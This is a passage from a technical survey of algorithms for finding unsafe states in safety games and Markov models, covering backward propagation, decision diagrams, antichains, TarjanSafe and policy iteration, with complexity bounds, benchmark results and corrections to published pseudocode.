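Two details of the printed algorithm affect these bounds. The first is the test for whether a state has become unsafe, which takes the minimum of Q(s,a) over all the actions in the state. Suppose a state has 1,000 actions and each leads directly to a fail state. The program repeats the test after each action it forbids, and if it checks the actions in the order it forbids them, it reads about half a million values in total. With a counter of the actions not yet forbidden, it needs 1,000 subtractions, and each test is a single comparison with zero. The bound of bp counts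 passes through the inner loop, so it bounds the running time only if each pass takes constant time, as it does with a counter.

The second detail is the setup, in which Prop-U assigns a value to every state and every pair, taking n + m steps. The theorem does not include these steps. They don't affect the worst case, but they can easily exceed the best case of Θ(|F|). In a model with a million states and one isolated fail state, the setup would take nearly all the running time.

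Chatterjee's *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) avoids this by creating a state's counter only when one of its successors first enters the set. The counter goes up from zero until it equals the state's number of moves. The total work is then proportional to the number of moves that start outside the target and end in the finished set. This assumes that the reverse lists already exist or that the program can compute a state's predecessors when needed.

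Chatterjee uses this bound to solve a game in which every state has a number and the lowest number visited decides the winner. His algorithm runs one backward computation for each number and deletes the resulting set before starting the next. Each move ends in at most one of the deleted sets, so all the computations together take linear time. The total could be quadratic if each computation took as long as reading the whole graph.

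For the same reason, adding fail states later takes little extra work. Suppose we decide, after the computation on the six-state system, that state 5 is also a fail state. The program marks 5, puts it on the worklist and continues with the existing counters. It inspects two more transitions, b from state 4 and a from state 5, and ends with the correct set {0, 3, 4, 5}. The program never follows a transition twice, however many fail states we add. Removing a fail state is harder, because some of the actions the program forbade may have become safe again.

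### Counting one action twice

A common programming error is to lower a state's counter each time an outcome of one of its actions turns out to be unsafe. If an action has two unsafe outcomes, the program then subtracts it twice.

The error changes the result if, for example, action b in state 1 may instead lead to 3 or 4. Both are unsafe, so b is still forbidden, but state 1 is still safe because action a leads to state 2. A program with this error lowers the counter of state 1 from 2 to 1 when it processes state 4, and from 1 to 0 when it processes state 3, so it marks state 1 as unsafe. Action a in state 2 leads to state 1, so the program then forbids it and marks state 2 as well. The result is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} instead of {0, 3, 4}.

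Applying Φ to this result does not reveal the error, because {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} is also a fixpoint, but checking the order of discovery does. In a correct run, every action of a newly marked state has an outcome that was marked earlier. Here, the only outcome of action a in state 1 is state 2, which was marked after state 1.

The error can make the set too large but never too small, since the program still makes every subtraction it should. An agent using the result would still be safe outside the set, but in this case it could no longer start in state 1 or 2.

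In the pseudocode above, the test "if not forbidden[s,a]" prevents the error. It also helps if an action's list contains the same outcome twice by mistake. Prop-U as printed doesn't have this problem, because setting Q(s,a) to 1 again changes nothing. The error can occur if a programmer replaces the minimum with a counter to save time and forgets to check whether Q(s,a) was already 1.

Versions for two-player graphs need the same protection. The TU Braunschweig notes give every position a counter, which starts at 1 if the player trying to reach the target (here the opponent) moves there, since one good move is enough, and at the number of available moves if the other player does. A position joins the set when its counter reaches zero, if it has not joined already.

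The 2023 version of Fijalkow and Horn's chapter lacks this last check for positions belonging to the player trying to reach the target. Their pseudocode adds such a position again each time it finds another move from it into the set, and so counts it again in the positions before it. If the added position has a move back to itself, the program never stops. Their proof assumes that the program updates each position at most once, so the method they describe in words is correct, and adding the check fixes the pseudocode.

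### The cost in states and actions

Authors express the cost of this algorithm differently. Könighofer and colleagues describe it as linear in the size of the graph. Schmalz and Jain also call Θ(bm) linear, because bm is the number of transitions. Here m is the number of state-action pairs, but in papers on graph games it is usually the number of edges.

If all n states have the same A actions, there are nA state-action pairs. Each pair has at most n outcomes, so there are at most n²A transitions. The worklist method therefore takes O(n²A) time, and repeated evaluation takes O(n³A). If each action has only a few outcomes, as when the wind can push a drone into one of two cells, the worklist method takes O(nA).

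The following limits apply to a model with 1,000 states and 10 actions in each.

| Most outcomes per action | Transitions | Worklist method | Repeated evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 2 | up to 20,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 1,000 | up to 10 million | 10 million | 10 billion |

The last figure is too high, because if every action could lead to every state, a single fail state would make all the others unsafe in the first round. But a model can have many transitions and still need many rounds. If each action in state i may lead to state i − 1, i itself or any higher-numbered state, the model has about half the maximum number of transitions, yet repeated evaluation still finds only one new unsafe state per round.

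*Generalised Reachability Games* (2026) states that the backward computation takes time linear in the number of edges, and that a graph with |V| positions has at most |V|² edges. This bound is too pessimistic for a game in which states and state-action pairs are separate positions, because moves only go from a state to one of its own pairs and from a pair to a state. With 1,000 states and 10,000 pairs, the bound is 121 million edges, but the actual maximum is about 10 million.

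### Memory

Fijalkow and Horn give the same bound for memory as for time, linear in the number of edges. The reverse lists use most of the memory, with one entry per transition. The program also stores a counter and a mark for each state, and a flag for each pair.

For example, a model with a million states, ten actions in each state and two outcomes per action has 10 million pairs and 20 million transitions. If the program identifies each pair by a four-byte number, the reverse lists take up 80 megabytes. The flags need a little over one megabyte and the counters about the same. Once the reverse lists are complete, the program can delete the original lists of outcomes, since the main loop does not use them.

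Repeated evaluation needs much less working memory. The marks take one bit per state, or 125 kilobytes in this example. If the program can calculate the outcomes of an action from a rule, such as the equations of motion of a drone, it does not need to store the transitions. Repeated evaluation may therefore be the better choice for a model that is too large for reverse lists but has only low ranks.

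Both methods still need some memory for every state or every unsafe state. In Schmalz and Jain's experiments, Prop-U ran out of memory while listing the fail states, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the problem description.

These bounds treat adding to a counter as a single step. Fijalkow and Horn point out that the time would grow by a further logarithmic factor on a Turing machine, because larger numbers take longer to process. On an ordinary computer, a counter fits into one machine word, so the assumption is reasonable.

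### Circuits and parallel computers

The computation has the same structure as a logic circuit. Let "true" mean unsafe for a state and forbidden for an action. An action is forbidden if one outcome *or* another is unsafe, so each state-action pair acts as an OR gate. A state is unsafe if one action *and* all the others are forbidden, so each state acts as an AND gate. For state 4 of the example, this gives

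unsafe(4) = unsafe(0) AND (unsafe(5) OR unsafe(0))

The circuit has no NOT gates, so changing an input from false to true can never change an output from true to false. Such circuits are called monotone. Φ has a least fixpoint because it is also monotone.

Unlike an ordinary circuit, the model can contain loops, such as the one between states 1 and 2. To remove them, one can copy all the gates for each round and connect each copy to the previous one. The resulting circuit has up to n layers with about bm connections each, so its total size matches the amount of computation needed for repeated evaluation.

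It is just as easy to turn a monotone circuit into a safety problem:

| Part of the circuit | Part of the model |
|---|---|
| input "true" | a fail state |
| input "false" | a state whose only action leads back to it |
| AND gate | a state with one action for each input, leading to that input's state |
| OR gate | a state with a single action whose outcomes are the states of all the inputs |

A gate's output is true exactly when its state is unsafe. Take the circuit (x OR y) AND z, where x and z are true and y is false. The OR gate's state is unsafe because its only action may lead to x, a fail state. The AND gate's state has two actions, one leading to the OR gate's state and the other to z, which is also a fail state, so it is unsafe too. If z were false, the agent could move to z and stay there forever.

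Evaluating a monotone circuit is a standard P-complete problem, meaning that a computer can solve it in polynomial time and can translate every other polynomial-time problem into it with little computation. The translation in the table therefore shows that deciding whether a state is unsafe is also P-complete. *Linear-Time Safe-Alternating DFS and SCCs* (Comin and Rizzi, 2016) and *Improved Algorithms for One-Pair and k-Pair Streett Objectives* report the same classification for the equivalent question on two-player graphs. Both also note that the problem has a linear-time algorithm, so a single processor can solve it quickly even though it is P-complete.

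The classification matters for computers with many processors. A problem is highly parallel if a polynomial number of processors can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of log n. If deciding whether a state is unsafe were highly parallel, every polynomial-time problem would be too. Most complexity theorists believe that some polynomial-time problems are not highly parallel, but nobody has proved it.

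The problem can be easy to parallelise even when the chain is long. With the 1,000-state chain, a thousand processors can first work out where each state leads after two steps, then combine pairs of results to cover four steps, then eight. Ten doublings cover 1,024 steps, more than the length of the chain. The same idea works whenever every state has only one action, because a state is then unsafe exactly if some path leads from it to a fail state. Comin and Rizzi note that this simpler problem is complete for nondeterministic logarithmic space, a class of problems known to be highly parallelisable.

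The problem is also easier when every action has exactly one outcome. A state is then safe if some path of n steps from it avoids all fail states, since a path that long must visit some state twice and the agent can repeat the loop forever. The difficulty for parallel computers comes from combining the agent's choices with the opponent's.

Extra processors can still save a lot of time in practice. All the checks within one round of repeated evaluation are independent, so different processors can run them at the same time. The rounds must run one after another, and their number depends on the highest rank in the model.

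## Finite state spaces too large to list

The worklist method takes time linear in the number of transitions, but a short description can define a huge number of states. If k yes/no variables describe a state, there are up to 2^k states. Thirty variables give about a billion states. With ten actions per state and two outcomes per action, the reverse lists need more than 100 gigabytes of memory, which a large server can hold. A hundred variables give about 10^30 states, too many for any computer to visit.

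Many applications describe their systems in this compact way. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* names three problems that researchers turn into safety games: building controllers from requirements in temporal logic, scheduling tasks on several processors, and making timed automata (state machines with clocks) deterministic. In all three, the game's size is at least exponential in the length of the input.

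### The complexity for circuits and programs

Suppose a circuit computes the next state from k state bits, some action bits and some input bits set by the environment. A program can list every combination of bits and run the worklist method, which takes time exponential in the number of bits. Deciding whether a state is unsafe is complete for exponential time, which means that every exponential-time problem translates into it, so no method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. When the states are listed, every polynomial-time problem translates into the unsafe-state problem in the same way.

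To see why, take any computation that runs for up to 2^k steps and imagine a table of its memory, with one row per step and one column per memory cell. On a Turing machine, the symbol in each cell of the table depends only on three cells in the row above. The table is far too large to write down, but a safety game can test a claim about a single cell:

1. The opponent claims that the computation ends with the answer "yes", which is a claim about one cell in the last row.
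2. The opponent names three symbols for the cells above that would produce the claimed symbol.
3. The agent disputes one of the three, and the game continues from step 2 with that claim, one row higher.
4. The top row holds the computation's input, so the circuit can check a claim about it directly. A true claim leads to a fail state, and a false one to a state where the agent is safe forever.

If the answer is "yes", the opponent can name the true symbols every time and force a failure. If the answer is "no", the opponent's first claim is false, and at least one of any three symbols that produce a false claim must be false. The agent disputes a false symbol each time, so the opponent's claim is still false when the game reaches the top row. The starting state is therefore unsafe exactly when the answer is "yes". A state of this game records only a row, a column and a few symbols, which takes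 little more than 2k bits, so a small circuit can describe the whole game.

Some exponential-time problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this problem has none either. The limit on parallel computers, by contrast, rests on an unproved conjecture. If every action has exactly one outcome, polynomial memory is enough to solve this problem, though the known algorithms may still take exponential time.

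These results concern the worst case. Real systems usually have some structure that a program can use.

### Removing irrelevant variables

Some variables have no effect on safety, and a program can find many of them. It lists the variables in the fail condition, then repeatedly adds every variable that affects the next value of one already listed, until there are no more to add. The listed variables are called the *cone of influence*. Two states that agree on every variable in the cone are either both safe or both unsafe, because the same actions and inputs lead to failure from both. The program can therefore delete all other variables without changing the answer, and each yes/no variable it deletes halves the number of states.

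Leaving a 16-bit delivery address out of the drone model, for example, reduces the number of possible states by a factor of 65,536. The battery level is in the cone of influence if an empty battery can cause a crash.

For a circuit, Brenguier and colleagues follow the wires backwards from the error bit and delete the variables they don't reach. This never deletes a variable that affects the error bit, though it may keep one that doesn't, for instance because its contributions cancel out. Deleting a variable that affects the error bit gives only an approximation, as does merging the states of a continuous system.

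Keeping track of rewards can account for a large part of the state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer et al., 2020) gives the example of an autonomous taxi that earns a reward once for each pick-up point it visits, so a model with rewards has to record which points the taxi has already visited. With 20 points, this record multiplies the number of states by about a million, but it doesn't affect whether the taxi collides with anything. In the paper's experiments, the safety-relevant part of the model was at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full model. Removing 34 yes/no variables is enough to shrink a model that much.

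The 2025 survey by Könighofer and colleagues claims that state-of-the-art shielding can handle environments with "billions of states". Its source is the paper by Jansen and colleagues, which four of the survey's five authors helped to write. The introduction to that paper gives no number of states, but says that model checking becomes applicable to realistic scenarios because the safety-relevant part is so small.

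Reducing a model of a few billion states by ten orders of magnitude would leave less than one state, so the full models in those experiments must have been larger. But we can infer little from the size of the full model about how many states a program can classify as safe or unsafe. The shields in the paper also use probabilities of failure, which require a different computation from the one for U. Könighofer and colleagues add that real applications may require far greater scalability.

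### Computing with sets of states

A set can have a short description even if it has many members. In a circuit with 100 state bits, the formula "the error bit is 1" describes half of the states. A program can apply Φ to such formulas without listing the states.

The usual data structure is the *binary decision diagram*, a graph of yes/no questions about the state bits, asked in a fixed order. To find out whether a state is in the set, one starts at the top, follows the branch for each bit's value and ends at "in" or "out". The program merges identical parts of the graph and leaves out any question whose two answers lead to the same place. For a given order of questions, each set then has exactly one diagram, so the program can easily check whether a round has changed the set.

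Let X(s) mean that state s is in the set X, and let δ(s,i,a) again be the next state after input i and action a. If the agent moves first, one backward step is

Φ(X)(s) = F(s) OR ∀a ∃i X(δ(s,i,a))

In words, s is a fail state, or for every action there is an input that leads into X. A program computes this in three steps:

1. It takes the formula for X and replaces each state bit with the formula for that bit's next value.
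2. It removes each input bit i by setting it to 0 in one copy of the formula and to 1 in another, and joining the copies with OR. This is the quantifier ∃i.
3. It removes each action bit in the same way, but joins the copies with AND. This is the quantifier ∀a.

The program then adds the fail states with one more OR. If the environment moves first, as in the circuits of Brenguier and colleagues, the quantifiers are ∃i ∀a, so the program removes the action bits first.

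In the coin game, for example, let the bit e be 1 if the agent has failed, let i be the side of the coin and let a be the agent's answer. The next value of e is "e OR a ≠ i". The computation starts with X = e, so the first step gives the same formula.

If the agent moves first, the program removes i and gets "(e OR a ≠ 0) OR (e OR a ≠ 1)", which is always true because a cannot equal both 0 and 1. Removing a changes nothing, so every state is unsafe. If the agent sees the coin first, the program removes a and gets "(e OR i ≠ 0) AND (e OR i ≠ 1)", which simplifies to e. Removing i leaves e, so only the failed state is unsafe.

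The time and memory this method needs depend on the size of the diagrams and the number of rounds. Suppose a chain like the earlier 1,000-state one has about a billion states, encoded in 30 bits. After each round, the unsafe states found so far are all those numbered up to some r. A diagram for this set needs at most 30 questions, one per bit, even if the set contains a billion states. But each round adds only one state, so the program needs about a billion rounds.

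### When decision diagrams grow

The order of the questions can greatly affect a diagram's size. Suppose two drones fly over a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells and collide if they are in the same cell. Each position takes 20 bits. If the questions cover the first bit of both positions, then the second bit of both, and so on, the diagram only has to check that each pair of bits matches, and it contains 60 questions. If the questions cover one drone's whole position first, the diagram has to keep track of all 20 bits before comparing them with the other position, and it contains 3,145,725 questions.

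A good order therefore puts variables that depend on each other close together. Diagrams tend to stay small if each variable interacts with only a few others, or if the set depends only on a simple total, such as the number of open valves. Finding the best order is a hard problem, so programs use rules of thumb.

Some sets have a large diagram under every variable order. The standard example is the middle digit of the product of two binary numbers. Most sets have no short description, because k variables allow 2^(2^k) different sets of states, far more than there are short descriptions. Even if the diagrams for F and U are small, the diagrams for the sets computed in the rounds in between may be large.

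A program based on decision diagrams won the synthesis track of the 2014 Synthesis Competition, a contest for programs that build controllers, but decision diagrams failed on Schmalz and Jain's planning benchmarks.

### Splitting a game into smaller ones

Brenguier and colleagues developed the winning program further by splitting the error condition. Designers often start with a list of separate requirements, but the circuit format used in the competition combines them into a single error bit. The program recovers some of the list by rewriting the formula for that bit. For example, the error condition

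x₁ AND NOT (x₂ AND NOT x₃ AND x₄)

is equivalent to

(x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (x₁ AND x₃) OR (x₁ AND NOT x₄)

Each of the three parts defines a sub-game in which only that part counts as failure. The sub-game contains only the variables in the cone of influence of its error condition, so it is often much smaller than the full game.

A state that is unsafe in any sub-game is also unsafe in the full game, but the reverse is not true. Suppose a state has two actions, one leading to a collision and the other to an empty battery. The agent can choose the second action in the collision sub-game and the first in the battery sub-game, so the state is safe in both. It is unsafe in the full game because each action leads to one of the two failures.

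The unsafe states of the sub-games are therefore only a starting point for the backward computation on the full game. Brenguier and colleagues tried three ways of combining the answers:

- **All at once:** The program combines the answers of all the sub-games and then runs the backward computation on the full game. It can first simplify the circuit, which only has to be correct for the moves that no sub-game has ruled out. All other moves lead to an error.
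- **In pairs:** The program merges two sub-games at a time and solves the result, until one game is left. It prefers pairs that share many variables, have few variables in total and produce a small diagram.
- **Back and forth:** The program takes one backward step in the full game, and then solves again any sub-game in which the new unsafe states rule out further states. It repeats this until nothing changes.

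They compared these with the program's best ordinary backward algorithm. The table shows how many problems each method solved.

| Benchmark | Problems | Ordinary | All at once | In pairs | Back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean matrix multiplication | 75 | 36 | 75 | – | – |
| Washing system | 256 | 132 | 152 | – | – |
| Load balancing | 68 | 38 | 44 | 45 | 45 |
| Generalised buffer | 46 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 11 |
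| AMBA bus arbiter | 108 | 106 | 84 | 76 | 93 |

Matrix multiplication suits the method best because each entry of the product depends on only one row and one column. In the washing system, the controller has to fill and empty tanks on request, but some tanks must not be full at the same time, so the sub-games are not independent.

Splitting made the results worse for the AMBA arbiter, which decides which part of a chip may use a shared connection. One possible reason is that an error occurs if all the assumptions about the environment hold and some guarantee fails. Each sub-game then includes all the assumptions, so it may be almost as large as the full game.

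Of all 674 problems, the ordinary algorithm solved 572, and at least one of the new methods solved 20 more. Only 351 of the problems could be split. Brenguier and colleagues recommend running all the algorithms in parallel, since none is best on every problem. The comparison uses programs and problems from the first years of the competition, so it is better evidence for the effect of splitting than for what current programs can solve.

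The number of variables was a poor guide to difficulty. Among the generalised buffers, the largest problem that any method solved had 22,662 state bits, while the smallest that no method solved had 590.

### Storing only the extreme states

In some systems, one state is clearly harder for the agent than another. Suppose one processor has to finish two jobs within the next ten steps and no other jobs will arrive. Each job needs between 1 and 10 more steps of work. Of the 100 combinations, 55 are unsafe because the total is more than 10. A program needs to store only the ten combinations with a total of exactly 11, such as (4,7). For example, (4,9) is unsafe because it requires at least as much work on each job as (4,7).

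The ten stored combinations form an *antichain*, a set in which no element is harder than another. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games with an Application to Real-time Scheduling* (Geeraerts, Goossens and colleagues, 2017) uses antichains to solve a larger version of this problem. Several tasks release jobs at unpredictable times, but each task must wait a minimum period between jobs. A scheduler assigns the jobs to processors and fails if any job misses its deadline. In the safety game, the scheduler is the agent and the tasks together are the opponent.

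A state records, for each task, how much work remains on its current job and how soon it may release the next one. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of tasks. One example in the paper has four tasks, with deadlines of up to 12 steps and jobs of up to 4 steps. The paper's formula gives an upper limit of about 48 million states for this example, and each further task of the same kind multiplies the limit by 70.

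One state is at least as hard as another if, for every task, at least as much work remains and the next job may arrive at least as soon. The same tasks must also have unfinished jobs in both states. This is necessary because a task in this model must finish its current job before it can release a new one, so having no work left is not always an advantage.

If the scheduler can meet all deadlines from the harder state, it can also meet them from the easier one by copying the decisions it would make in the harder state. When it would run a task in the harder state, it runs the same task in the easier state if the remaining work is equal, and can let the task wait if the easier state has less work left for it. The tasks could release in the harder state any jobs they release in the easier one, so the easier state never becomes the harder of the two. Therefore, every state harder than an unsafe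 state is also unsafe.

The program of Geeraerts and colleagues searches forward from the starting state and passes information backwards when it finds an unsafe state. It stores the easiest states it has found to be unsafe and the hardest states that may still be safe. If it reaches a state that is easier than one of these possibly safe states, it explores the easier state only if the harder one turns out to be unsafe.

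They compared this with a program that lists the whole game and then works backwards. There were two processors, and each row of the table used one generated set of tasks.

| Tasks | States, full list | Time, full list | States, antichains | Time, antichains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,742 | 0.1 seconds | 257 | 0.04 seconds |
| 4 | 23,502 | 6 seconds | 1,153 | 0.5 seconds |
| 5 | 316,779 | 7 minutes | 11,573 | 38 seconds |
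| 6 | 1,537,393 | 54 minutes | 12,306 | 50 seconds |
| 7 | 7,651,916 | 13 hours | 91,955 | 22 minutes |
| 8 | out of memory | – | 1,037,341 | 48 hours |

A third program searched forward in the same way but without antichains. It explored almost as many states as the full list and was slower, so the saving comes from the order on the states, not from the forward search.

Antichains delay the exponential growth but do not remove it. Going from seven tasks to eight multiplied the number of explored states by 11 and the time by 133. In a larger experiment with 2,100 sets of three tasks, the program explored about 7% as many states as the others but needed about 20% of their time. Updating the antichains also takes time, and Geeraerts and colleagues found that a simple update method was the main bottleneck.

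The method also requires an order on states in which the agent can copy its moves from a harder state in an easier one, and the opponent can copy its moves from an easier state in a harder one. Geeraerts and colleagues give examples of orders that do not meet the agent's condition, for which their algorithm can return a policy that fails. A drone's battery charge provides a suitable order if more charge is never a disadvantage. The drone's position usually does not provide one, since a cell that is farther from one building may be closer to another.

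## Deciding one state without computing the whole set

The methods so far compute the whole set of unsafe states, or a short description of it. Often the question is only whether one state is safe. A program can then search forwards from that state for a single safe policy. The policy needs to cover just the states it can reach, so the search can stop once it finds a group of states, none of them a fail state, in which every chosen action leads only to states in the group.

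If a search from state 1 of the six-state system tries action a first, it reaches state 2. Trying a again takes it back to state 1, so it can answer "safe" after two transitions without encountering the fail state.

### Finding faults in a learned policy

Jain and colleagues use this kind of search to test policies that neural networks have learned. They first simulate the policy to find runs in which it fails. Choosing outcomes at random rarely makes a reasonably good policy fail, so they choose outcomes that seem to bring the run closer to failure.

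The program next looks for the faults responsible, which are actions that the policy takes in a safe state and that may lead to an unsafe one. Finding a state from which the policy fails and another policy would not is insufficient to identify a fault. If a car accelerates towards a wall, the corner that it turned 27 steps earlier may also be such a state, even though the car did nothing wrong there.

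Suppose a policy for the six-state system chooses b wherever it has a choice, and a run visits states 1, 3, 2, 4 and 0. This run contains two faults. The first is choosing b in state 1, which leads to the unsafe state 3. In state 3, b could have led to the fail state but happened to lead to state 2, which is safe. The second is choosing b in state 2, which leads to state 4.

The program has to determine which states on the run are safe and which outcomes of the policy's actions are unsafe. It works through the run from the end to the beginning and stores each result. For example, once it has determined that state 4 is unsafe, it can use that result when it checks state 3.

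### TarjanSafe

The algorithm that Jain and colleagues developed for these questions, TarjanSafe, is a depth-first search, which follows one line of moves as far as it can before it tries another. To examine a state s, it does the following:

1. If s is a fail state or the program has stored it as unsafe, the answer is "unsafe". If the program has stored s as safe, the answer is "safe".
2. Otherwise the program adds s to the current path and tries its actions in turn. An action passes if each of its outcomes is either on the current path already or gets the answer "safe" when the program examines it in the same way.
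3. As soon as one action passes, the answer is "safe". If none does, the program stores s as unsafe.
4. The program takes s off the path.

An outcome that is already on the current path closes a loop, and a loop without fail states is safe. But the program hasn't finished examining that earlier state, so it assumes for now that the state is safe. If every action in s fails the test even with this assumption, s is certainly unsafe, and the program can store that answer immediately. The program may have to withdraw a "safe" answer if the earlier state turns out to be unsafe.

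The program therefore stores a "safe" answer only if that answer doesn't depend on any state earlier on the path. It checks this using Tarjan's 1972 algorithm for finding strongly connected components, which are groups of states that can all reach one another.

### A billion paths through 62 states

Schmalz and Jain show that TarjanSafe can take time exponential in the number of states. Their example has a start state, d layers of two states each, and a final state. Every state has a single action. In the start state and in each layer except the last, the action may lead to either state in the next layer. In the last layer, it leads to the final state, and in the final state, it leads back to the start.

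There are no fail states, so every state is safe. But each "safe" answer depends on the start state, which stays on the path until the end, so the program cannot store any of these answers. It therefore examines a state again each time it reaches that state by a different path.

With d layers, the example has 2d + 2 states and 2^d paths from the start to the final state. At 30 layers, it has 62 states and 121 transitions, and the program examines the final state 1,073,741,824 times. Each further layer adds two states and doubles the time. Backward propagation would finish at once because the example has no fail states to start from.

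Schmalz and Jain say the worst case is at least proportional to 2^m, where m is the number of state-action pairs. The example has m = 2d + 2 pairs, so it has 2^(m/2 − 1) paths. This is about the square root of 2^m, which is smaller than their bound but still exponential in m.

### Policy iteration

Schmalz and Jain's alternative is to guess a complete policy, find out where it goes wrong and repair it. The simple version is called nPI, for "naïve policy iteration". It begins with any policy and with marks on the fail states, then repeats these steps:

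1. It lists all the states that the current policy can reach from the start state.
2. It goes through the list, as far as possible examining a state after the states it leads to, and marks each state in which every action has a marked outcome.
3. If the list contains no marked state, the policy is safe and the program stops. If the start state has a mark, no safe policy exists and the program stops.
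4. Otherwise it builds a new policy that avoids actions with marked outcomes wherever it can.

For example, starting from state 1 of the six-state system, the policy that always prefers b can reach all six states. In the first round, the program marks 4 and 3 in addition to 0. It doesn't mark 1 or 2, because each still has action a. The new policy chooses a in both, so it reaches only states 1 and 2, and the second round ends with the answer "safe".

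Each round follows every transition at most a constant number of times, so it takes O(bm) time. To bound the number of rounds, suppose that the start state is unmarked but the repaired policy can still reach a marked state. A run that does so must pass from an unmarked state to a marked one. The program would have chosen a different action in that unmarked state if one avoided marked outcomes, so every action there has a marked outcome, and the program now marks the state. Every round after the first therefore either decides whether the start state is unsafe or marks at least one new state. The first round may mark none because the initial policy is arbitrary. With n states, the total time is O(bmn), the same bound as for repeated evaluation of Φ.

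The improved version, iPI, builds the policy and checks it at the same time. It tries the actions of each state in a fixed order and abandons an action when it finds an unsafe outcome. It also examines each state at most once per round. If it reaches a state it has already seen in that round and not marked, it returns "maybe safe" and moves on. TarjanSafe makes this assumption only for states on the current path. The broader assumption prevents the exponential repetition but can be wrong, so iPI may need several rounds.

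A small example with a loop shows how this happens. A start state has two actions, one leading to P and the other to Q. The only action in P may lead to Q or to a fail state, and the only action in Q leads to P. The start state, P and Q are all unsafe.

In the first round, iPI goes from the start state to P and then to Q. Q leads back to P, which it has already visited, so it treats Q as possibly safe. It then finds that P may lead to failure and marks P. Back at the start state, it tries the second action, which leads to Q. It accepts this action because it has already visited Q and has no record that its verdict on Q relied on P. In the second round, P is marked from the beginning, so the program marks Q and then the start state.

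The same example shows why TarjanSafe has to repeat its work. The pseudocode in the technical report keeps a provisionally safe state on the stack after the program has finished examining it. A program that followed this pseudocode literally would need only linear time for the layered example, but here it would accept Q at the second attempt and wrongly declare the start state safe. The exponential-time proof assumes that states leave the stack as soon as the program has finished examining them, which gives the right answer in both examples.

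The printed version of iPI also needs a correction. It starts another round whenever it has met an unsafe state, even one it then avoided. From state 1 of the six-state system, with b first in the order, it would meet state 3 in every round and never stop. It should start another round only if it has marked a new state. If a round marks no new states, the policy is safe, because all the "maybe safe" states then lead only to one another.

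| Algorithm | Best case, if the start is safe | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Backward propagation (Prop-U) | number of fail states | bm |
| TarjanSafe | number of states in the smallest safe policy | exponential |
| nPI and iPI | number of states in the smallest safe policy | at most bmn |

The size of a policy here is the number of states it can reach. TarjanSafe and policy iteration achieve the best case only if they guess a smallest safe policy at the first attempt and don't create a state's entry until they first reach it. If the start state is unsafe, all four algorithms may finish after one or two steps.

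### The experiments

Jain and colleagues tested several algorithms on up to 1,000 states from each problem, with limits of 12 GB of memory and 30 minutes per state. Value iteration, which evaluates every state repeatedly, almost always ran out of memory while building the state space. TarjanSafe and two search methods adapted from Markov decision processes, LRTDP and LAO*, classified almost all the states in a fraction of a second. TarjanSafe was the most effective overall, though LRTDP did slightly better on the hardest unsafe states.

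TarjanSafe, when applied to whole failing runs, found at least one fault in 86% of them, and almost always exactly one. Every failing run that contains a safe state also contains a fault, because at some point it must pass from a safe state to an unsafe one. So in the remaining 14%, either all the states were unsafe or the search did not finish. The test also depends on finding failing runs. In the blocksworld problems, which are about stacking blocks, a thousand attempts with each search method produced none.

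They also tried an easier-looking question, whether a safe policy exists that differs from the learned one at most once or twice in any run. This was no faster for finding avoidable failures, and it missed many of them because a typical repair puts the agent into a safe loop, where a changed decision counts again each time the agent goes round. Showing that no such repair exists was usually much quicker than showing that a state is unsafe, but it proves less, since a larger repair might still work.

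Schmalz and Jain compared TarjanSafe with iPI on larger versions of these problems:

- variants of blocksworld and of a transport problem in which actions have uncertain outcomes
- three control problems without uncertainty: a bouncing ball, a car following another, and an inverted pendulum
- a truck that carries packages along a line, in one direction or both
- a new problem based on the game *Flappy Bird*.

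The policies under test were neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. Each computation was limited to 12 GB of memory and 15 minutes. The largest problems had 80 integer variables with an upper bound of 70, which allows roughly 10^147 combinations of values.

Even so, iPI classified almost all the states within a second. iPI and TarjanSafe did not differ significantly across all the problems combined, but iPI scaled exponentially better for safe states in Flappy Bird.

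In Flappy Bird, the bird moves up or down at each step and may also move right. When it reaches the right-hand edge, it returns to the left, so a safe policy has to keep it flying around the obstacles for ever. Many different paths lead to the same position, and the course forms one large loop, as in the layered example. When the start state was unsafe, the two algorithms were about equally fast, because they could prove it unsafe before exploring all the paths. Schmalz and Jain designed the problem to expose exponential growth, so it shows that such growth can occur in a recognisable task, but not how common it is.

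Backward propagation ran out of memory on these benchmarks, both state by state and with decision diagrams. The diagrams could represent the fail states compactly, but they grew too large after a few backward steps.

The algorithm with the best worst-case bound was therefore the least useful one in practice. Suppose a system has 100 on/off switches and fails whenever the first is on, and the agent always has an action that changes nothing. Backward propagation has to list about 6 × 10^29 fail states. A forward search from any other state may need to look at only that state, because doing nothing is a safe policy. A decision diagram would also handle this example easily, but in the benchmarks the sets became complicated after a few steps, while safe loops remained easy to find.

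Forward search also works well on unsafe states when failure is close, and in the benchmarks it rarely had to search deeply. If failure is many steps away, or if every safe policy must handle a huge number of possible outcomes, forward search can be as infeasible as computing U.

Schmalz and Jain also had iPI try actions in the model's order, in the learned policy's order of preference, and in a random order. All three orders led to safe policies quickly, and the model's order was fastest only because it required no sorting or shuffling. This suggests that most of these problems have many safe policies. If safe policies are rare, the order may matter much more.

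Schmalz and Jain call iPI the best current algorithm for this problem in their framework, but they tested it only against TarjanSafe. Planners that search for a way to reach a goal could also solve the problem after a simple change to the model. The change adds a goal state as a possible outcome of every action outside the fail states, and makes the fail states impossible to leave. Under the fairness assumption, an agent is then guaranteed to reach the goal eventually if and only if it can never fail. Schmalz and Jain did not compare iPI with these planners, partly because the planners use a different modelling language from their benchmarks.

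### On-the-fly algorithms for games

Forward search for safety is older than TarjanSafe. In 2005, *Efficient On-the-fly Algorithms for the Analysis of Timed Games*, by Cassez, David and colleagues, introduced an algorithm for games with clocks that builds on an earlier method by Liu and Smolka. "On the fly" means the program constructs the game while it searches. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* describes the version for finite safety games, called OTFUR.

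OTFUR explores forwards from the start state and assumes that each new state is safe until it finds otherwise. For each state, it keeps a list of the moves to recheck if that state turns out to be unsafe, and it uses this list to pass the result backwards. It therefore combines a forward search with the backward method, but needs reverse lists only for the states it has visited.

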